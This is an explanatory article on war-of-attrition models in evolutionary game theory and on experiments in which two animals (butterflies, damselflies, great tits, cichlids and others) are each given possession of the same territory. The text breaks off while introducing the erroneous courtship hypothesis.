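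Rare mistakes about ownership determine how long animals that believe they are owners evolve to fight. When both sides believe they are the owner, one is the real owner and the other is a mistaken intruder. The strategy they share is therefore tested equally often in animals for which the site is worth 12 and animals for which it is worth 8. Selection responds to the average value, so the limits on how long they will fight follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10.

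This is enough to deter intruders. An intruder that knew its role and waited for the owner to leave would lose 10 on average to gain a site worth 8. Its expected net loss would be 2, so leaving is now strictly better.

The opposite convention, in which intruders stay and owners leave, fails when some owners mistake themselves for intruders and stay too. The same averaging gives limits with a mean of 10. An owner that knew its role could break the convention and lose 10 on average in fighting to win a site worth 12, a net gain of 2. This agrees with Parker and Rubenstein's conclusion that mistakes leave only the "commonsense" ESS, in which the side with less to gain retreats. The argument holds even when the difference in value is very small, but selection against the wrong choice is then correspondingly weak.

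### Errors in both roles

An owner may also mistake itself for an intruder. Parker and Rubenstein found that very rare mistakes in both roles do not fundamentally change the ESS, but that animals believing they are in role B should have an "infinitesimal" tendency to persist.

An example shows why. Suppose each side misjudges its role with probability 0.05, independently of the other, and the values are still 12 for real owners and 8 for real intruders. Both sides then hold the same belief in 9.5 per cent of encounters. Half of these are double claims, and in the other half both sides believe they are intruders.

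If both animals left at once in such an encounter, one that stayed a moment longer could take the site with almost no effort. Selection therefore favors hesitating before leaving. But if every animal hesitated for the same time, one that hesitated slightly longer would do better, so selection again produces a spread of limits.

The result is that the two beliefs lead to separate ranges of persistence:

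- A contestant that believes it is the intruder draws a limit between 0 and s, where s is about 1.0 in this example. It accepts a loss of 0.5 on average.
- A contestant that believes it is the owner draws a limit above s. Beyond that point its limits follow the same exponential distribution as before, so it accepts an average loss of about 11.

The boundary s is −10 ln(1 − m), where m is the probability that both sides hold the same belief. It is 0.2 at an error rate of 1 per cent and 0.02 at 0.1 per cent. As errors become rarer, the persistence of a side that believes it is the intruder falls towards zero, while that of a side that believes it is the owner does not.

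Three conditions rule out other arrangements when errors are rare:

- There can be no gap between the ranges. If nobody left between losses of 1 and 3, a contestant planning to leave at 3 could leave just after 1 and have the same chance of winning.
- The ranges cannot overlap. If they did, a mutant could persist longer when it believed it was the owner and correspondingly less when it believed it was the intruder. It would do as well as everyone else against the common type and better against other mutants, since most encounters pair one belief with the other.
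- Self-believed owners must have the upper range. A self-believed intruder that stayed beyond s would recover only about 0.8 units for each unit it spent. If the ranges were reversed, a self-believed owner that stayed beyond s would recover about 1.2, so the arrangement would collapse.

The last condition depends on the difference in value. If the site were worth 10 to both sides, the return would be exactly 1 in either case.

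*The asymmetric war of attrition*, a 1981 working paper by Hammerstein and Parker, analyzed contests of this kind, and they followed it with a journal article in 1982. A University of Maryland lecture slide, *Asymmetric war-of-attrition*, summarizes the general problem in similar terms. The contestant with the larger V/k should win, where V is the value of the resource and k is the rate of cost, but the contestants may not know which of them that is, and two different giving-up times may result.

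### Is there a single stable outcome?

The calculations so far assume that everyone in the same role values the site equally. In *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, Nalebuff and Riley (1985) instead let the value vary between contestants, each of whom knows only their own, as in Harsanyi's argument. They found a continuum of equilibria.

In their model, each contestant knows only the distribution of values its opponent might place on the prize, and an animal that values the prize more stays longer. The contestants also belong to two classes that both can recognize, such as young and old. Class need not affect value or cost.

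One equilibrium ignores the classes. In the others, members of one class persist longer than members of the other that value the prize equally, and the difference can be arbitrarily large. Each of these is self-sustaining. For example, if older animals usually hold out for a long time, younger ones do better to leave early, and because they leave early, older ones lose little by being prepared to hold out.

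Nalebuff and Riley's main example has values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the cost each contestant will accept before leaving, in the equilibrium that ignores classes and in one of the unequal equilibria:

| Value of the prize to the contestant | Classes ignored | Passive class | Aggressive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 1.20 |

In the unequal equilibrium, a passive contestant that values the prize at 0.8 persists for only as long as an aggressive one that values it at 0.5. Aggressive contestants usually win, but a passive one that values the prize highly enough can still be hard to beat.

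These equilibria are strict, so they satisfy Maynard Smith's condition for evolutionary stability. The extreme case, in which one class never concedes and the other always concedes at once, fails this condition. Against an opponent that always concedes at once, a mutant willing to stay for any length of time above zero does just as well as one that never leaves, so the reserve strategy can drift here too.

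Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, confirm that the continuum of equilibria always exists when both sides draw their values from the same distribution. They distinguish two forms. When values are spread evenly from zero, the theory does not determine how aggressive each side is relative to the other. If every contestant values the prize at or above some positive minimum, as in a Pareto distribution, the undetermined quantity is how many contestants on one side concede immediately.

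If ownership is the visible difference between the classes, the model therefore does not determine how long an owner will persist, but it does suggest that contests can last longer when both sides believe they are the owner. Suppose owners are the aggressive class in the table and two rivals both value the site at 0.8. Normally the intruder would leave at a cost of 0.39. If both believed they were the owner, they would continue to a cost of 1.20. This assumes that mistakes are too rare for selection to have adjusted the strategies to them.

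#### Small perturbations

Nalebuff and Riley also suggested a way to get a single equilibrium. If there is a small chance that an animal becomes enraged and never gives in, then threatening to persist for a very long time becomes risky, because the opponent may be one that will not leave.

Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, developed this approach for contestants whose values come from different distributions. He considered three separate changes to the model:

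- Each contestant has a small chance of being unable to leave.
- The winner pays a small part of the cost it was prepared to accept, as well as the cost of the actual contest.
- The contest has a distant time limit, after which chance decides the winner.

Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero show that adding a small chance that a contestant never leaves is mathematically equivalent to adding a small penalty on the winner's own limit. Each change leaves essentially one equilibrium.

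Myatt found that as the change becomes vanishingly small, the side perceived as weaker almost always leaves at once, even when the prize is worth more to it than to its opponent. Perceived strength here depends on the chance of very high valuations. Suppose one side's values are exponentially distributed with a mean of 2 and the other's with a mean of 1. The first side is 2.7 times as likely to have a value above 2, but 148 times as likely to have a value above 10. Its threat to fight for a very long time is therefore much more credible, which gives it an advantage from the start of the contest.

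When values are normally distributed, the side with the greater variance is stronger in this sense even if its mean value is lower. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, likewise found that greater uncertainty about a contestant tends to make it stronger.

Myatt's result could explain why intruders normally leave so quickly. If animals expect owners to value a site slightly more, even a small difference could settle the contest. However, he noted that the exit is instant, rather than just rapid, only if the perturbation is very small, and that for any given perturbation, contestants that are nearly alike still fight.

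A double claim also violates an assumption of the model. Myatt's contestants share the same beliefs about the distribution each side's value comes from, so they agree on who is perceived as weaker. Two contestants who both believe they are the owner disagree about this, and each stays because it expects the other to leave. The argument for instant exit therefore applies to ordinary encounters between an owner and an intruder, but not to double claims.

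### Learning during a fight

In the basic war of attrition, contestants choose their limits before the fight and never revise them. But an animal about to give up might stay if it saw that its opponent was tiring, as Geritz points out in lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011).

Maynard Smith and Parker had already studied a contest in which the two sides learn about each other as they fight. They imagined two rams butting heads in a series of rounds. The stronger ram wins each round with probability x. Both rams know x, and so know how unequal the contest is, but neither knows at the start which of them is stronger.

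Winning the contest is worth 10. The loser of each round suffers damage, which starts at 1 and doubles every round, reaching 16 in the fifth. After losing a round, a ram decides whether to retreat or fight another. To keep the analysis simple, Maynard Smith and Parker assume that this decision depends only on the latest round.

They calculated the stable mixture of quitting points for different values of x:

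| Chance that the stronger ram wins a round (x) | Quits after losing round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% | 0 | 0 | 72% |
| 0.55 | 29% | 0 | 0 | 71% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 17% | 0 | 69% |
| 0.65 | 0 | 36.7% | 4.6% | 58.7% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When x = 1, the first round reveals everything, so the loser leaves. When x = 0.5, losing one round doesn't help a ram predict the next, and most rams are prepared to continue to the fourth round. A ram that lost all four rounds would have suffered damage of 15 while fighting for a prize worth 10.

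Parker and Rubenstein studied a similar problem in which contestants can learn their roles only by fighting, at a cost. The result depends on how quickly they gain information relative to the cost, and on whether contests normally become more intense, less intense or neither. Selection favours short contests when costs are high relative to the value of the resource, when each round is very informative about fighting ability, and when one side is much stronger.

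A fight between well-matched rivals who both believe they are the owner lacks the last of these conditions, and neither rival can learn much from one round about who will win the next. The fight could therefore last a long time unless fighting takes a lot of energy or carries a high risk of injury.

#### Can contestants discover who owns the site?

Rivals in these models learn their relative strength. A ram that loses three rounds has good reason to think it is weaker, but no reason to think it arrived second.

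Three later models of fighting have the same limitation, because their rules for retreat don't use evidence about who was there first. According to the review *Agonistic display or courtship behavior*, these models have been the focus of recent empirical research. In the sequential assessment model, fighting is a way to sample the opponent's strength, and an animal retreats when it recognizes that it is weaker. In the cumulative assessment model, it retreats when the costs imposed by its own and its opponent's actions reach a threshold. In the war of attrition, only the costs of its own actions count.

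An opponent's refusal to leave is some evidence about ownership. In the calculation where 5 per cent of intruders mistake themselves for the owner, a contestant that believes it is the owner is right about 95 per cent of the time. If its opponent stays, both must believe they are the owner, and the probability falls to 50 per cent because either one is equally likely to be wrong.

Continuing to fight does not help a contestant learn whether it is the real owner. Real owners and mistaken intruders draw their persistence limits from the same distribution, so an opponent is equally likely to persist in either case, and the probability that the contestant is the owner stays at 50 per cent however long the fight lasts. To learn more, the contestant would need evidence about the history of the site, such as signs of an earlier occupant.

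If such evidence appeared, its effect would depend on who received it. In the example where the site is worth 12 to a real owner and 8 to an intruder, an intruder that discovered its mistake would expect to lose 2 by waiting for its opponent to give up, so it should leave regardless of its losses so far. But an owner that became certain of its ownership would expect to gain 2 by waiting. If the intruder remained mistaken, the fight would then continue until the intruder reached its limit, and the further fighting would take an average of 10 from each side instead of 5.

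When both sides can see the same evidence about who owned a site, they may fight only until it clearly favours one of them. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) models a contest in which the costs of fighting depend on conditions that change at random and that both sides observe. In the only equilibrium, each side surrenders once conditions are bad enough for it, and both fight on while conditions are in between. The model concerns costs rather than ownership, but public evidence about ownership could have a similar effect if the site were worth less to the intruder.

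## What happened when experimenters gave two animals the same territory?

Biologists have created double claims by letting two rivals each occupy the same place before bringing them together. Butterflies, damselflies, great tits and baboons fought in these experiments. Most of the samples were small, and the experiments differed in what each rival had experienced before the two met.

### Alternate days on one hilltop

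Maynard Smith and Parker's 1976 account of the butterfly fight came from the American biologist Larry Gilbert. He studied *Papilio zelicaon*, a swallowtail whose males occupy hilltops in California, where unmated females fly to find a mate. There are more males than hilltops. When a strange male reaches an occupied hilltop, the owner challenges it and the stranger soon leaves.

Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in darkness while the other was out. After two weeks he released both on the same day. They fought for a long time and injured each other before one withdrew. Maynard Smith and Parker took this as evidence that prior occupancy normally settles contests over hilltops. They saw no obvious reason why an owner should be the better fighter or have more to gain, so they thought this was probably an uncorrelated asymmetry.

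Alternating the days gave both males about equal time on the hilltop, so neither had an obviously better claim. But this was only one contest between one pair, and the only comparison is with ordinary hilltop encounters. Maynard Smith and Parker don't say how long either kind lasted.

Maynard Smith knew of the experiment only from Gilbert himself. In an interview for Web of Stories, an online archive of spoken recollections, he said that he had presented the ownership game at a seminar in Austin, Texas, and told the audience he didn't believe animals really behaved this way. Gilbert then stood up and described the butterflies, which he had studied for his doctorate. Maynard Smith also said that he had never seen the work published and always had to cite it as an anecdote.

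Maynard Smith's spoken version gives a slightly different schedule. One male had the hilltop on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, the other had it on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, and they met on a Sunday. So one male had been there first and the other most recently. Even if the species had a rule for such cases, the males had no obvious way to apply it, because they had never met on the hilltop before.

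### A second male in the same sunspot

The British zoologist Nick Davies ran a similar experiment on speckled wood butterflies in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, between 25 July and 30 August 1976, and published it two years later. He had not read Maynard Smith and Parker's paper when he began. Sridhar interviewed him about the experiment in *Revisiting Davies 1978* (2018).

Male speckled wood butterflies perch in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and inspect whatever flies past, looking for females. The patches move with the sun, and one male that Davies watched for about six hours followed his for 20 or 30 metres. Other males patrol the canopy and sometimes come down to a patch. If the patch already has an owner, the two males circle each other in a spiral flight that lasts a few seconds. In the encounters Davies watched, the owner was always the one that returned to the patch.

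Some biologists at the time doubted that butterflies defended territories, and thought such flights might just space them out. Davies therefore removed owners, and each time the next visitor settled in the sunspot and began to defend it. He also spent seven and a half hours in an ash tree counting females, and found that males in sunspots met more of them than males in the canopy did, although the statistical evidence was weak.

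Davies tried to create two owners by releasing a second male into an occupied sunspot without the first one noticing. The owner usually spotted the newcomer during the release and chased it off, and Davies recalled succeeding only five times. When the two males eventually met, they fought far more intensely than in an ordinary encounter.

Davies didn't film these fights or record which male ended up with the sunspot, and told Sridhar he would do both if he repeated the study. The trials therefore provide no evidence about whether the first or second male had an advantage.

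Encounters between speckled wood males also last longer in some places than the few seconds Davies reported for ordinary flights. *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (Wickman and Wiklund, 1983) reports that filmed encounters averaged 50 and 85 seconds in the first two days and then became shorter.

### When does a returning owner fight?

In another part of the study, Davies caught the owner of a sunspot, waited until another male had settled there, and released the first male. The newcomer won every time, even when it had been there for only a minute or two and the original owner had held the sunspot for hours.

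This result astonished Davies, who had expected long possession to count for more. He got the idea for the experiment from pied wagtails. On days when food is scarce, a wagtail leaves its territory to feed elsewhere but keeps coming back to chase off intruders. Davies wondered whether this stopped newcomers from staying long enough to learn the territory and become hard to remove. He spent a winter trying and failing to catch wagtails to test this, then turned to butterflies because they were easier to catch.

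Time in the net might have left the original owners less able to defend a sunspot. To check, Davies released some of them onto empty sunspots, where they quickly settled again. This shows that captured males still wanted a sunspot, but it is weaker evidence that they could still fight for one, since they had no opponent. Later research did not confirm the removal result. Leimar and McNamara report that an owner that had left a sunspot for a while typically won it back after an aerial contest. Davies now thinks he was too quick to explain the result by an arbitrary rule of ownership.

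Taken at face value, the two parts of the Wytham study imply that past possession was not enough to make these butterflies fight. A returning male that found a rival in its sunspot retreated, as an intruder does. But in the five double introductions, both males were already in the sunspot when they met, so neither had arrived to find it occupied.

In Kummer's enclosure, whichever male hamadryas baboon arrived second gave way. But when an experimenter removes a male from a wild troop, other males take over his females, and they fight him for ownership when he is brought back. Maynard Smith and Parker compared this procedure with Gilbert's because in both, each side has had possession.

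The contrast between the two baboon results suggests that a male respects another's possession of a female unless he previously had her himself. But the stakes also differed, because the second male in the enclosure could gain one female, while a male returning to his troop may have lost several. Maynard Smith and Parker don't report how many males were involved or how long the fights lasted.

The best evidence about returning owners comes from birds. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)* (1982), Krebs removed resident pairs from their territories for short periods and released them once replacement pairs had moved in. The contests that followed were longer and more often physical than the species' ordinary contests, both those between established neighbours and those between residents and intruders.

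Krebs also varied how long the replacement pair had the territory to itself. As this time increased, contests became more escalated at first and then less so. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win.

Double claims would produce this pattern if a pair gradually comes to treat a territory as its own and gradually stops doing so when it is away. After a very short absence, only the original residents would act as owners, and the replacements would leave. After a long absence, only the replacements would act as owners. After an intermediate absence, both pairs would act as owners and fight. A pair might also fight harder because a territory becomes more valuable to it with time, which could also lead to the most fighting after intermediate absences.

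### Which of two residents wins?

Marden and Waage (1990), in *Escalated damselfly territorial contests are energetic wars of attrition*, used double residency to study what settles a contest when ownership cannot. They worked with *Calopteryx maculata*, a damselfly whose males hold territories by the water, where they obtain and guard mates. When they made both males in each of 13 neighbouring pairs residents of the same territory, long, escalated contests followed.

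The males' fat reserves correlated with winning more often than their size or the physical traits that affect flight did. Marden and Waage measured fat after each contest, so the fight itself could have caused part of the difference between winner and loser. But both males had fought for the same length of time, so the loser had probably started with less fat unless it had used energy much faster.

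Marden and Waage found the same pattern in 11 natural contests in which a persistent intruder displaced a resident, which helps to show that fat matters outside staged fights. These contests can't test whether double residency causes escalation, because Marden and Waage chose ones that intruders had won, and most intruders don't persist. The relevant comparison for escalation is again with the species' ordinary encounters, which the resident usually wins.

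Fat reserves were highest in young males that had just appeared at the water, and lowest in immature and older males. Males rarely feed while on their territories, so a long fight uses energy they can't quickly replace. Marden and Waage suggest that a large reserve may let some young males overcome residents' usual advantage.

#### Do the males assess each other?

American Scientist's *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (1998) adds that the male with less fat gave up in more than 90 per cent of the staged contests, which means at least 12 of the 13 pairs. If fat made no difference, the leaner male would give up this often in fewer than one in 500 such series. Marden later staged more contests with a colleague, Bob Rollins, and the figure for the combined data was 86 per cent.

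The contests provide little evidence that each male judges its rival's strength and leaves if it is the weaker. Damselflies store fat internally, and Marden found no correlation between fat and visible traits such as body length or wingspan. If the males could still assess each other, evenly matched pairs should fight longest, because they would take longer to discover which was stronger. The first set of contests showed no such relationship. In the combined data, it appeared in contests that lasted more than 500 seconds, but differences in strength explained only 14 per cent of the variation in how long those contests lasted.

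Mesterton-Gibbons, Marden and the biologist Lee Dugatkin therefore developed a war of attrition in which each male knows only its own reserves. A male's strategy is the proportion of its reserves it will use before leaving. Suppose every male will use up to 60 per cent, and one with 10 units of fat meets one with 6. The leaner male leaves after using 3.6 units. The fatter male has also used 3.6, but would have used up to 6. In this model the fatter male always wins, even though neither male learns anything about the other.

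The model also predicts that losers of longer contests will have more fat remaining. In the example, the loser starts with 6 units of fat and leaves with 2.4. If it had started with 8, it would have stayed until it had used 4.8 and left with 3.2. In the contests of more than 500 seconds, the loser's remaining fat explained 29 per cent of the variation in length. American Scientist considers the comparison with 14 per cent inconclusive, because both figures leave most of the variation unexplained.

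The more energy a male is prepared to use in a contest, the less likely it is to give way to a rival it could have outlasted, but the more it wastes against rivals that were always going to outlast it. This trade-off produces an ESS only if reserves vary enough within the population. Their standard deviation has to be above a certain fraction of the mean, which depends on how much using up fat harms the male but is never much more than 0.5. For Marden's damselflies the figure was 0.51.

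The earlier calculation of how long two animals should fight when both believe they are the owner treated the rivals as equals. But in damselflies, how long a male will fight before giving up seems to depend partly on his fat reserves, and the outcome is far from random.

### Long disputes without an experimenter

Two residents can also come to claim the same territory without an experimenter's involvement. Waage linked such cases to long fights in a 1988 paper, *Confusion over residency and the escalation of damselfly territorial disputes*. The confusion could arise while an owner is away, as the wagtails were on their feeding trips. A second animal probably settles less often while the owner is present, since Davies found that difficult to arrange even deliberately.

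Harvey and Hubbard (1987), in *Observations on the reproductive behaviour of Orthemis ferruginea (Fabricius) (Anisoptera)*, described two kinds of dispute in a territorial dragonfly in Trinidad. Over nine days in 1985, they watched two artificial pools in the garden of a research station from early morning until sunset, choosing at random which pool to observe in each half-hour. They had individually marked 20 males. Each pool had at most one resident male, which chased other males away. Residents had good reason to do this, since they obtained 35 of the 42 matings near the water by males of known status.

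Most disputes consisted of one or two quick flights away from the pool, after which the winner returned to its perch or resumed patrolling. In the others, the males made repeated flights, often circled the pool, and occasionally crashed into each other. Harvey and Hubbard defined a long dispute as one lasting more than a minute.

| | Short disputes | Long disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Number observed | 103 | 27 |
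| Mean duration | 16.9 seconds (from 29 disputes on one day) | 5.3 minutes |
| Resident present beforehand | Always | In 17; not clearly in 5; unknown in 5 |
| Won by the resident | 92, with the winner's status unknown in 11 | 10 of 17 |
| Won by the intruder | None known | 7 of 17 |

The mean for long disputes is an average of logarithms, which reduces the influence of extreme cases, such as one dispute that lasted more than an hour. Disputes that intruders won lasted a mean of 6.3 minutes, compared with 4.0 for those that residents won, but the difference was not statistically significant.

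The difference in who won is much clearer. Residents won every short dispute in which Harvey and Hubbard knew the winner's status, but intruders won 7 (41 per cent) of the 17 long disputes that began with a definite resident. If both males in a long dispute were acting as owners and were equally strong, each would win about half the time. The intruders' record is compatible with this, since a fair coin tossed 17 times would land heads seven times or fewer 31 per cent of the time.

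The same numbers could arise without confusion about ownership. Some intruders may have known the pool was occupied but been strong enough to make fighting for it worthwhile. Harvey and Hubbard only observed the males and did not manipulate who had held a pool, so their study cannot show what either male believed. Both kinds of dispute were also most frequent at times of day when mating was common, and males may persist longer when the pool is more valuable.

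Some long disputes, but no short ones, began when two males reached an empty pool at almost the same time. Neither male already held the pool, so there was no ownership to be mistaken about. A long fight alone therefore does not show that both males believed they were the owner.

### Possession and belief

In every experiment, the experimenters gave both rivals some history of possession and then recorded what happened when they met. Experimenters can control who has occupied a site and for how long, but they have to infer whether an animal believes it owns the site. If a long fight is the only sign that both animals believed this, it cannot also be independent evidence that the belief caused the fight.

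Experimenters could get independent evidence by watching how each animal treats other rivals before the two meet. Davies did this to some extent when he saw that replacement males had begun to defend their new sunspots, but that was in the removal experiments, where the original owners gave way on their return. In the interview he described no such test of the second male in the double introductions.

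The experiments also don't quite match the model of role errors, in which one contestant is the real owner and the other is mistaken. Gilbert's swallowtails had each held the hilltop for about half of the two weeks. Each male was right about its own history but lacked information about the other's visits, and an observer who knew the whole schedule would have had trouble saying which was the owner. The replacement great tits come closer to the model, because they moved into a territory whose residents were only temporarily absent.

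## Are these fights caused by mistaken ownership or by something else?

An animal that has held a territory may believe it is the owner, but it has also learned about the place and has usually beaten other animals to keep it. That knowledge or those wins could make it fight longer when a second resident appears, even if it made no mistake about who arrived first. Another proposal is that male butterflies are not fighting at all, because neither can tell that the other is male.

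### A site that becomes more valuable with time

A territory may be worth more to an animal the longer the animal has held it. Krebs argued this for great tits, and Kokko and colleagues cite similar arguments for European robins and a parasitoid wasp. A resident learns where to find food or females and has already been through the disputes with neighbours that a newcomer would still face.

If animals strictly followed an ownership convention, a rise in the site's value would not start a fight, because an intruder would leave however much it wanted the site, provided that the owner's reserve was large enough. Value would matter if animals ignored ownership and each stayed for as long as the site was worth it. In Nalebuff and Riley's example, an owner that values the site at 0.8 will stay for up to 0.81 units of time, and a newcomer that values it at 0.5 leaves after 0.19. If the newcomer's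 value rises to 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.8, the contest lasts 0.32, 0.50 and 0.81 units. Two residents would therefore fight about four times as long as a resident and a newcomer, although neither was mistaken about anything.

On this account, fights should lengthen steadily the longer the newcomer has stayed. If fights depend instead on whether the newcomer believes it is the owner, the change should be sudden. The newcomer should retreat immediately in each encounter until it starts to act as the owner, and then fight as owners do.

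Averages can hide such a switch, because animals may switch at different times. Suppose a contest lasts 10 seconds if the newcomer acts as an intruder and 300 seconds if it acts as an owner. If 10, 50 and 90 per cent of newcomers have switched after one, two and three hours, the mean rises smoothly from 39 to 155 to 271 seconds, even though every contest lasts either 10 or 300 seconds. Experimenters therefore need to look at individual contests. If newcomers mistake their role, fewer should leave immediately after longer stays, but fights with the rest should last about as long on average. If newcomers instead come to value the resource more, the fights themselves should get longer.

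#### Half an hour in a sunspot

The best evidence for the importance of value comes from an experiment on speckled wood butterflies by Bergman, Olofsson and Wiklund (2010), which the blog post *Knowledge is power for the sun spot owners* (2011) describes. They put two males in an outdoor cage with one large sunspot and several small ones, waited until one male took over the large sunspot, and then removed that male. The loser then spent 30 minutes as the resident. Thirty of these losers repeatedly met a female during that time, and another 30 were alone.

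When the original winner came back, half of the males that had met a female defeated it, in longer and more intense fights. Most of the males that had been alone lost, and those contests ended quickly.

In both groups, the second male had held the sunspot for the same time, and the returning male had held it too. If occupation alone made a male act as the owner, both groups should have had long fights. The groups differed only in what the second male had experienced there. Leimar and McNamara consider the result broadly consistent with a war of attrition in which the value of winning varies at random.

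Role error could still explain these fights if a male needs some sign of success before it treats a sunspot as its own. Meeting a female would then have changed the male's role as well as the sunspot's value. Parker and Rubenstein's value-to-cost rule makes the two explanations even harder to separate, since a rise in value can move an animal into the role that fights. But if males need more than time on a site, giving two of them turns on the same site does not guarantee that both will treat it as their own.

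#### Longer absences in a cichlid fish

O'Connor, Reddon and colleagues (2015), in *Motivation but not body size influences territorial contest dynamics*, instead varied how long the owner was kept off his territory. They studied wild *Neolamprologus pulcher* in Lake Tanganyika, a cichlid fish that lives in groups on permanent territories, each with one dominant breeding pair. Divers caught the breeding male and kept him in a covered bucket near the territory for about 4.5 or 20 hours. By the time they released him there, a male from outside the group had usually taken over.

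The two males fought in 32 cases, for about two minutes on average. Usurpers were more aggressive after the longer removals, and the fitted estimates imply that fights lasted roughly twice as long. The males also locked jaws and pushed against each other more often, which uses a lot of energy and risks injury.

The usurpers seem to have acted as owners even after the short removals. They won 15 of those 21 contests, and in another 27 trials the returning male fled without engaging. If a few hours were enough for most usurpers to switch roles, role error doesn't explain why fights doubled in length between 4.5 and 20 hours. Growing value does explain it, and O'Connor and colleagues favour that explanation. They also write that longer possession probably gave the usurpers a greater sense of ownership, which is close to the role-error explanation.

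The comparison has weaknesses. O'Connor and colleagues did not know when each usurper had moved in. All the long removals ended in the morning, when these fish feed more, and all the short ones ended in the afternoon. The original males in the long removals also had more time to recover from capture. O'Connor and colleagues doubt that time of day explains everything, because only the usurpers became detectably more aggressive.

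That finding is also hard to explain by growing value. In a simple war of attrition, a fight lasts until the loser reaches its limit, and usurpers won nine of the 11 contests after long removals. More determined usurpers would not have lengthened fights they were going to win anyway. On that model, the original males must also have held out for longer, perhaps because they had recovered from capture.

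One comparison does separate the effect of a territory's value from the effect of having owned it. The original males had all owned the disputed territory, but some had only that one while others had several. Those with only one were more aggressive, presumably because they had more to lose, but their fights were not detectably longer.

#### Rising and falling escalation

We cannot tell from two removal times whether fights lengthen gradually or suddenly. Krebs varied the replacement great tits' time on the territory in finer steps, and escalation first rose and then fell. In Nalebuff and Riley's example, escalation would only rise as the newcomer came to value the site more. Once the newcomer valued it at more than 0.8, the original owner would always leave first, at 0.81, and the contest's length would stay the same.

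Explaining a later fall also requires assuming either that the absent pair comes to value the territory less or that the rivals can tell which of them wants it more. Role error requires a similar assumption about the absent pair, so the peak does not favour either explanation. Kokko and colleagues list Krebs's study among those in which ownership affected who won and fighting ability did not, but they add that ownership may have been correlated with the territory's value.

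The hairstreak butterfly *Chrysozephyrus smaragdinus* provides evidence of a more gradual effect. *Agonistic display or courtship behavior* reports that males that have held the contested territory longer tend to chase opponents longer and therefore win, regardless of size or physical condition. The review gives similar results for the speckled wood and one other butterfly. These results fit a value that grows with time better than a single switch, though a mixture of males that had and had not switched could produce the same trend.

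### Evenly matched winners

Strong or aggressive animals win more contests, so they are overrepresented among territory owners, while weaker ones keep searching. An ordinary intruder is therefore often outclassed and leaves quickly, but two owners have both shown that they can win a territory. If animals assess each other as they fight, two owners should fight for longer.

One of Kokko and colleagues' models gives an idea of how large this effect could be. In it, half of all newborn animals are strong and half are weak, and a strong animal always beats a weak one. At equilibrium, 94 per cent of owners are strong, compared with 48 per cent of animals without a territory. If pairs form at random, the two animals are equally strong in 48 per cent of encounters between an owner and an intruder, and in 89 per cent of encounters between two owners.

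If long fights occurred only between equally strong opponents, contests between two owners would on average last less than twice as long as ordinary ones. That difference is too small to turn encounters of a few seconds into fights of several minutes. A finer range of strengths could produce a larger effect, but being evenly matched would still have to lengthen fights greatly.

Speckled wood butterflies provide good evidence that winners differ from losers. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, experimented on two populations and concluded that naturally aggressive males accumulate as residents and keep winning because each win makes another more likely. They rejected both the idea that residency is an arbitrary cue in this species and the idea that residents win because the sun has warmed them.

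Kokko and colleagues point out that Kemp and Wiklund's contests always began immediately. Intruders in those populations may therefore not respect ownership at all, and owners may win only because they are better fighters. If so, these populations have no ownership convention that a double claim could disrupt.

It is less clear what makes a speckled wood a good fighter. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, put pairs of males in a cage in Sweden and watched at least three contests in each of 127 trials. Once one male became dominant, they never saw the order reversed. Neither body mass nor age predicted the winner. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* also reports that age and body form had little influence, but that more active and exploratory males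 were more likely to win. Those males had never been in a territorial contest before, so earlier wins cannot explain the difference.

#### Evidence from the field

Wickman and Wiklund observed 17 cases in which a male speckled wood returned after a few minutes' absence and won its sunspot back from a newcomer. The returning male may have won because it was stronger, or because it still acted as the owner and the newcomer had not yet begun to act as one.

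After a week, the encounters they filmed had shortened to an average of 10 seconds. Matched strength could explain this if the first contests were between males of every quality and later ones were between established winners and habitual losers. Role error could also explain it if fewer males claimed the same sunspot once they had settled.

Wickman and Wiklund themselves explained the decline by a change in the value of sunspots. They suggested that sunspots are more attractive as meeting places in cool weather, so owning one brings less benefit as the days get warmer. The decline followed the season most closely, but it was also correlated with daily maximum temperature and the density of males.

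Bergman and colleagues' cage trials confirm that holding a sunspot can help a male mate. The dominant males obtained 82 of the 127 matings, including 48 of the 54 in which the male was known to have detected the female in the large sunspot. Elsewhere in the cage, the losers did as well as the winners.

#### Unequal residents

The experiment in which losers held the sunspot for half an hour also tests whether two residents fight for a long time only because they are well matched. One male in each pair had already beaten the other, so on that explanation all the contests should have been short. They were short when the loser had been alone in the sunspot, but long when he had met a female there. Meeting a female would not have made the pair more equal in strength, unless it somehow made him a better fighter.

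Role error has trouble explaining the short contests, because both males had been residents. Its defenders could reply that the second male had just lost to the same opponent and may have learned to give way to him wherever they met.

Other species offer little support for matching. In Marden and Waage's damselflies, the difference in fat between opponents predicted how long they fought only weakly, at best. In the cichlids, differences in size had no detectable effect on the length of contests, but O'Connor and colleagues think this was probably because nearly all the pairs were similar in size.

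A better test would be to release a proven winner into another male's territory, where it had never been the owner. If fights run long because the males are evenly matched, this pair should fight for about as long as two residents of the same site. If fights run long because both males believe they are the owner, the newcomer should leave.

### Males that mistake a rival for a mate

All of these explanations assume that the males know they are facing a rival. Takeuchi, Yabuta and Tsubaki (2016) challenged that assumption for flying insects in *The erroneous courtship hypothesis*.

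The hypothesis addresses a difficulty with the war of attrition. Butterflies have no weapons, and a male that circles its opponent uses energy without obviously harming the opponent. An opponent that ignored the display and stayed in the territory would lose nothing, so it is hard to see why either male should display.

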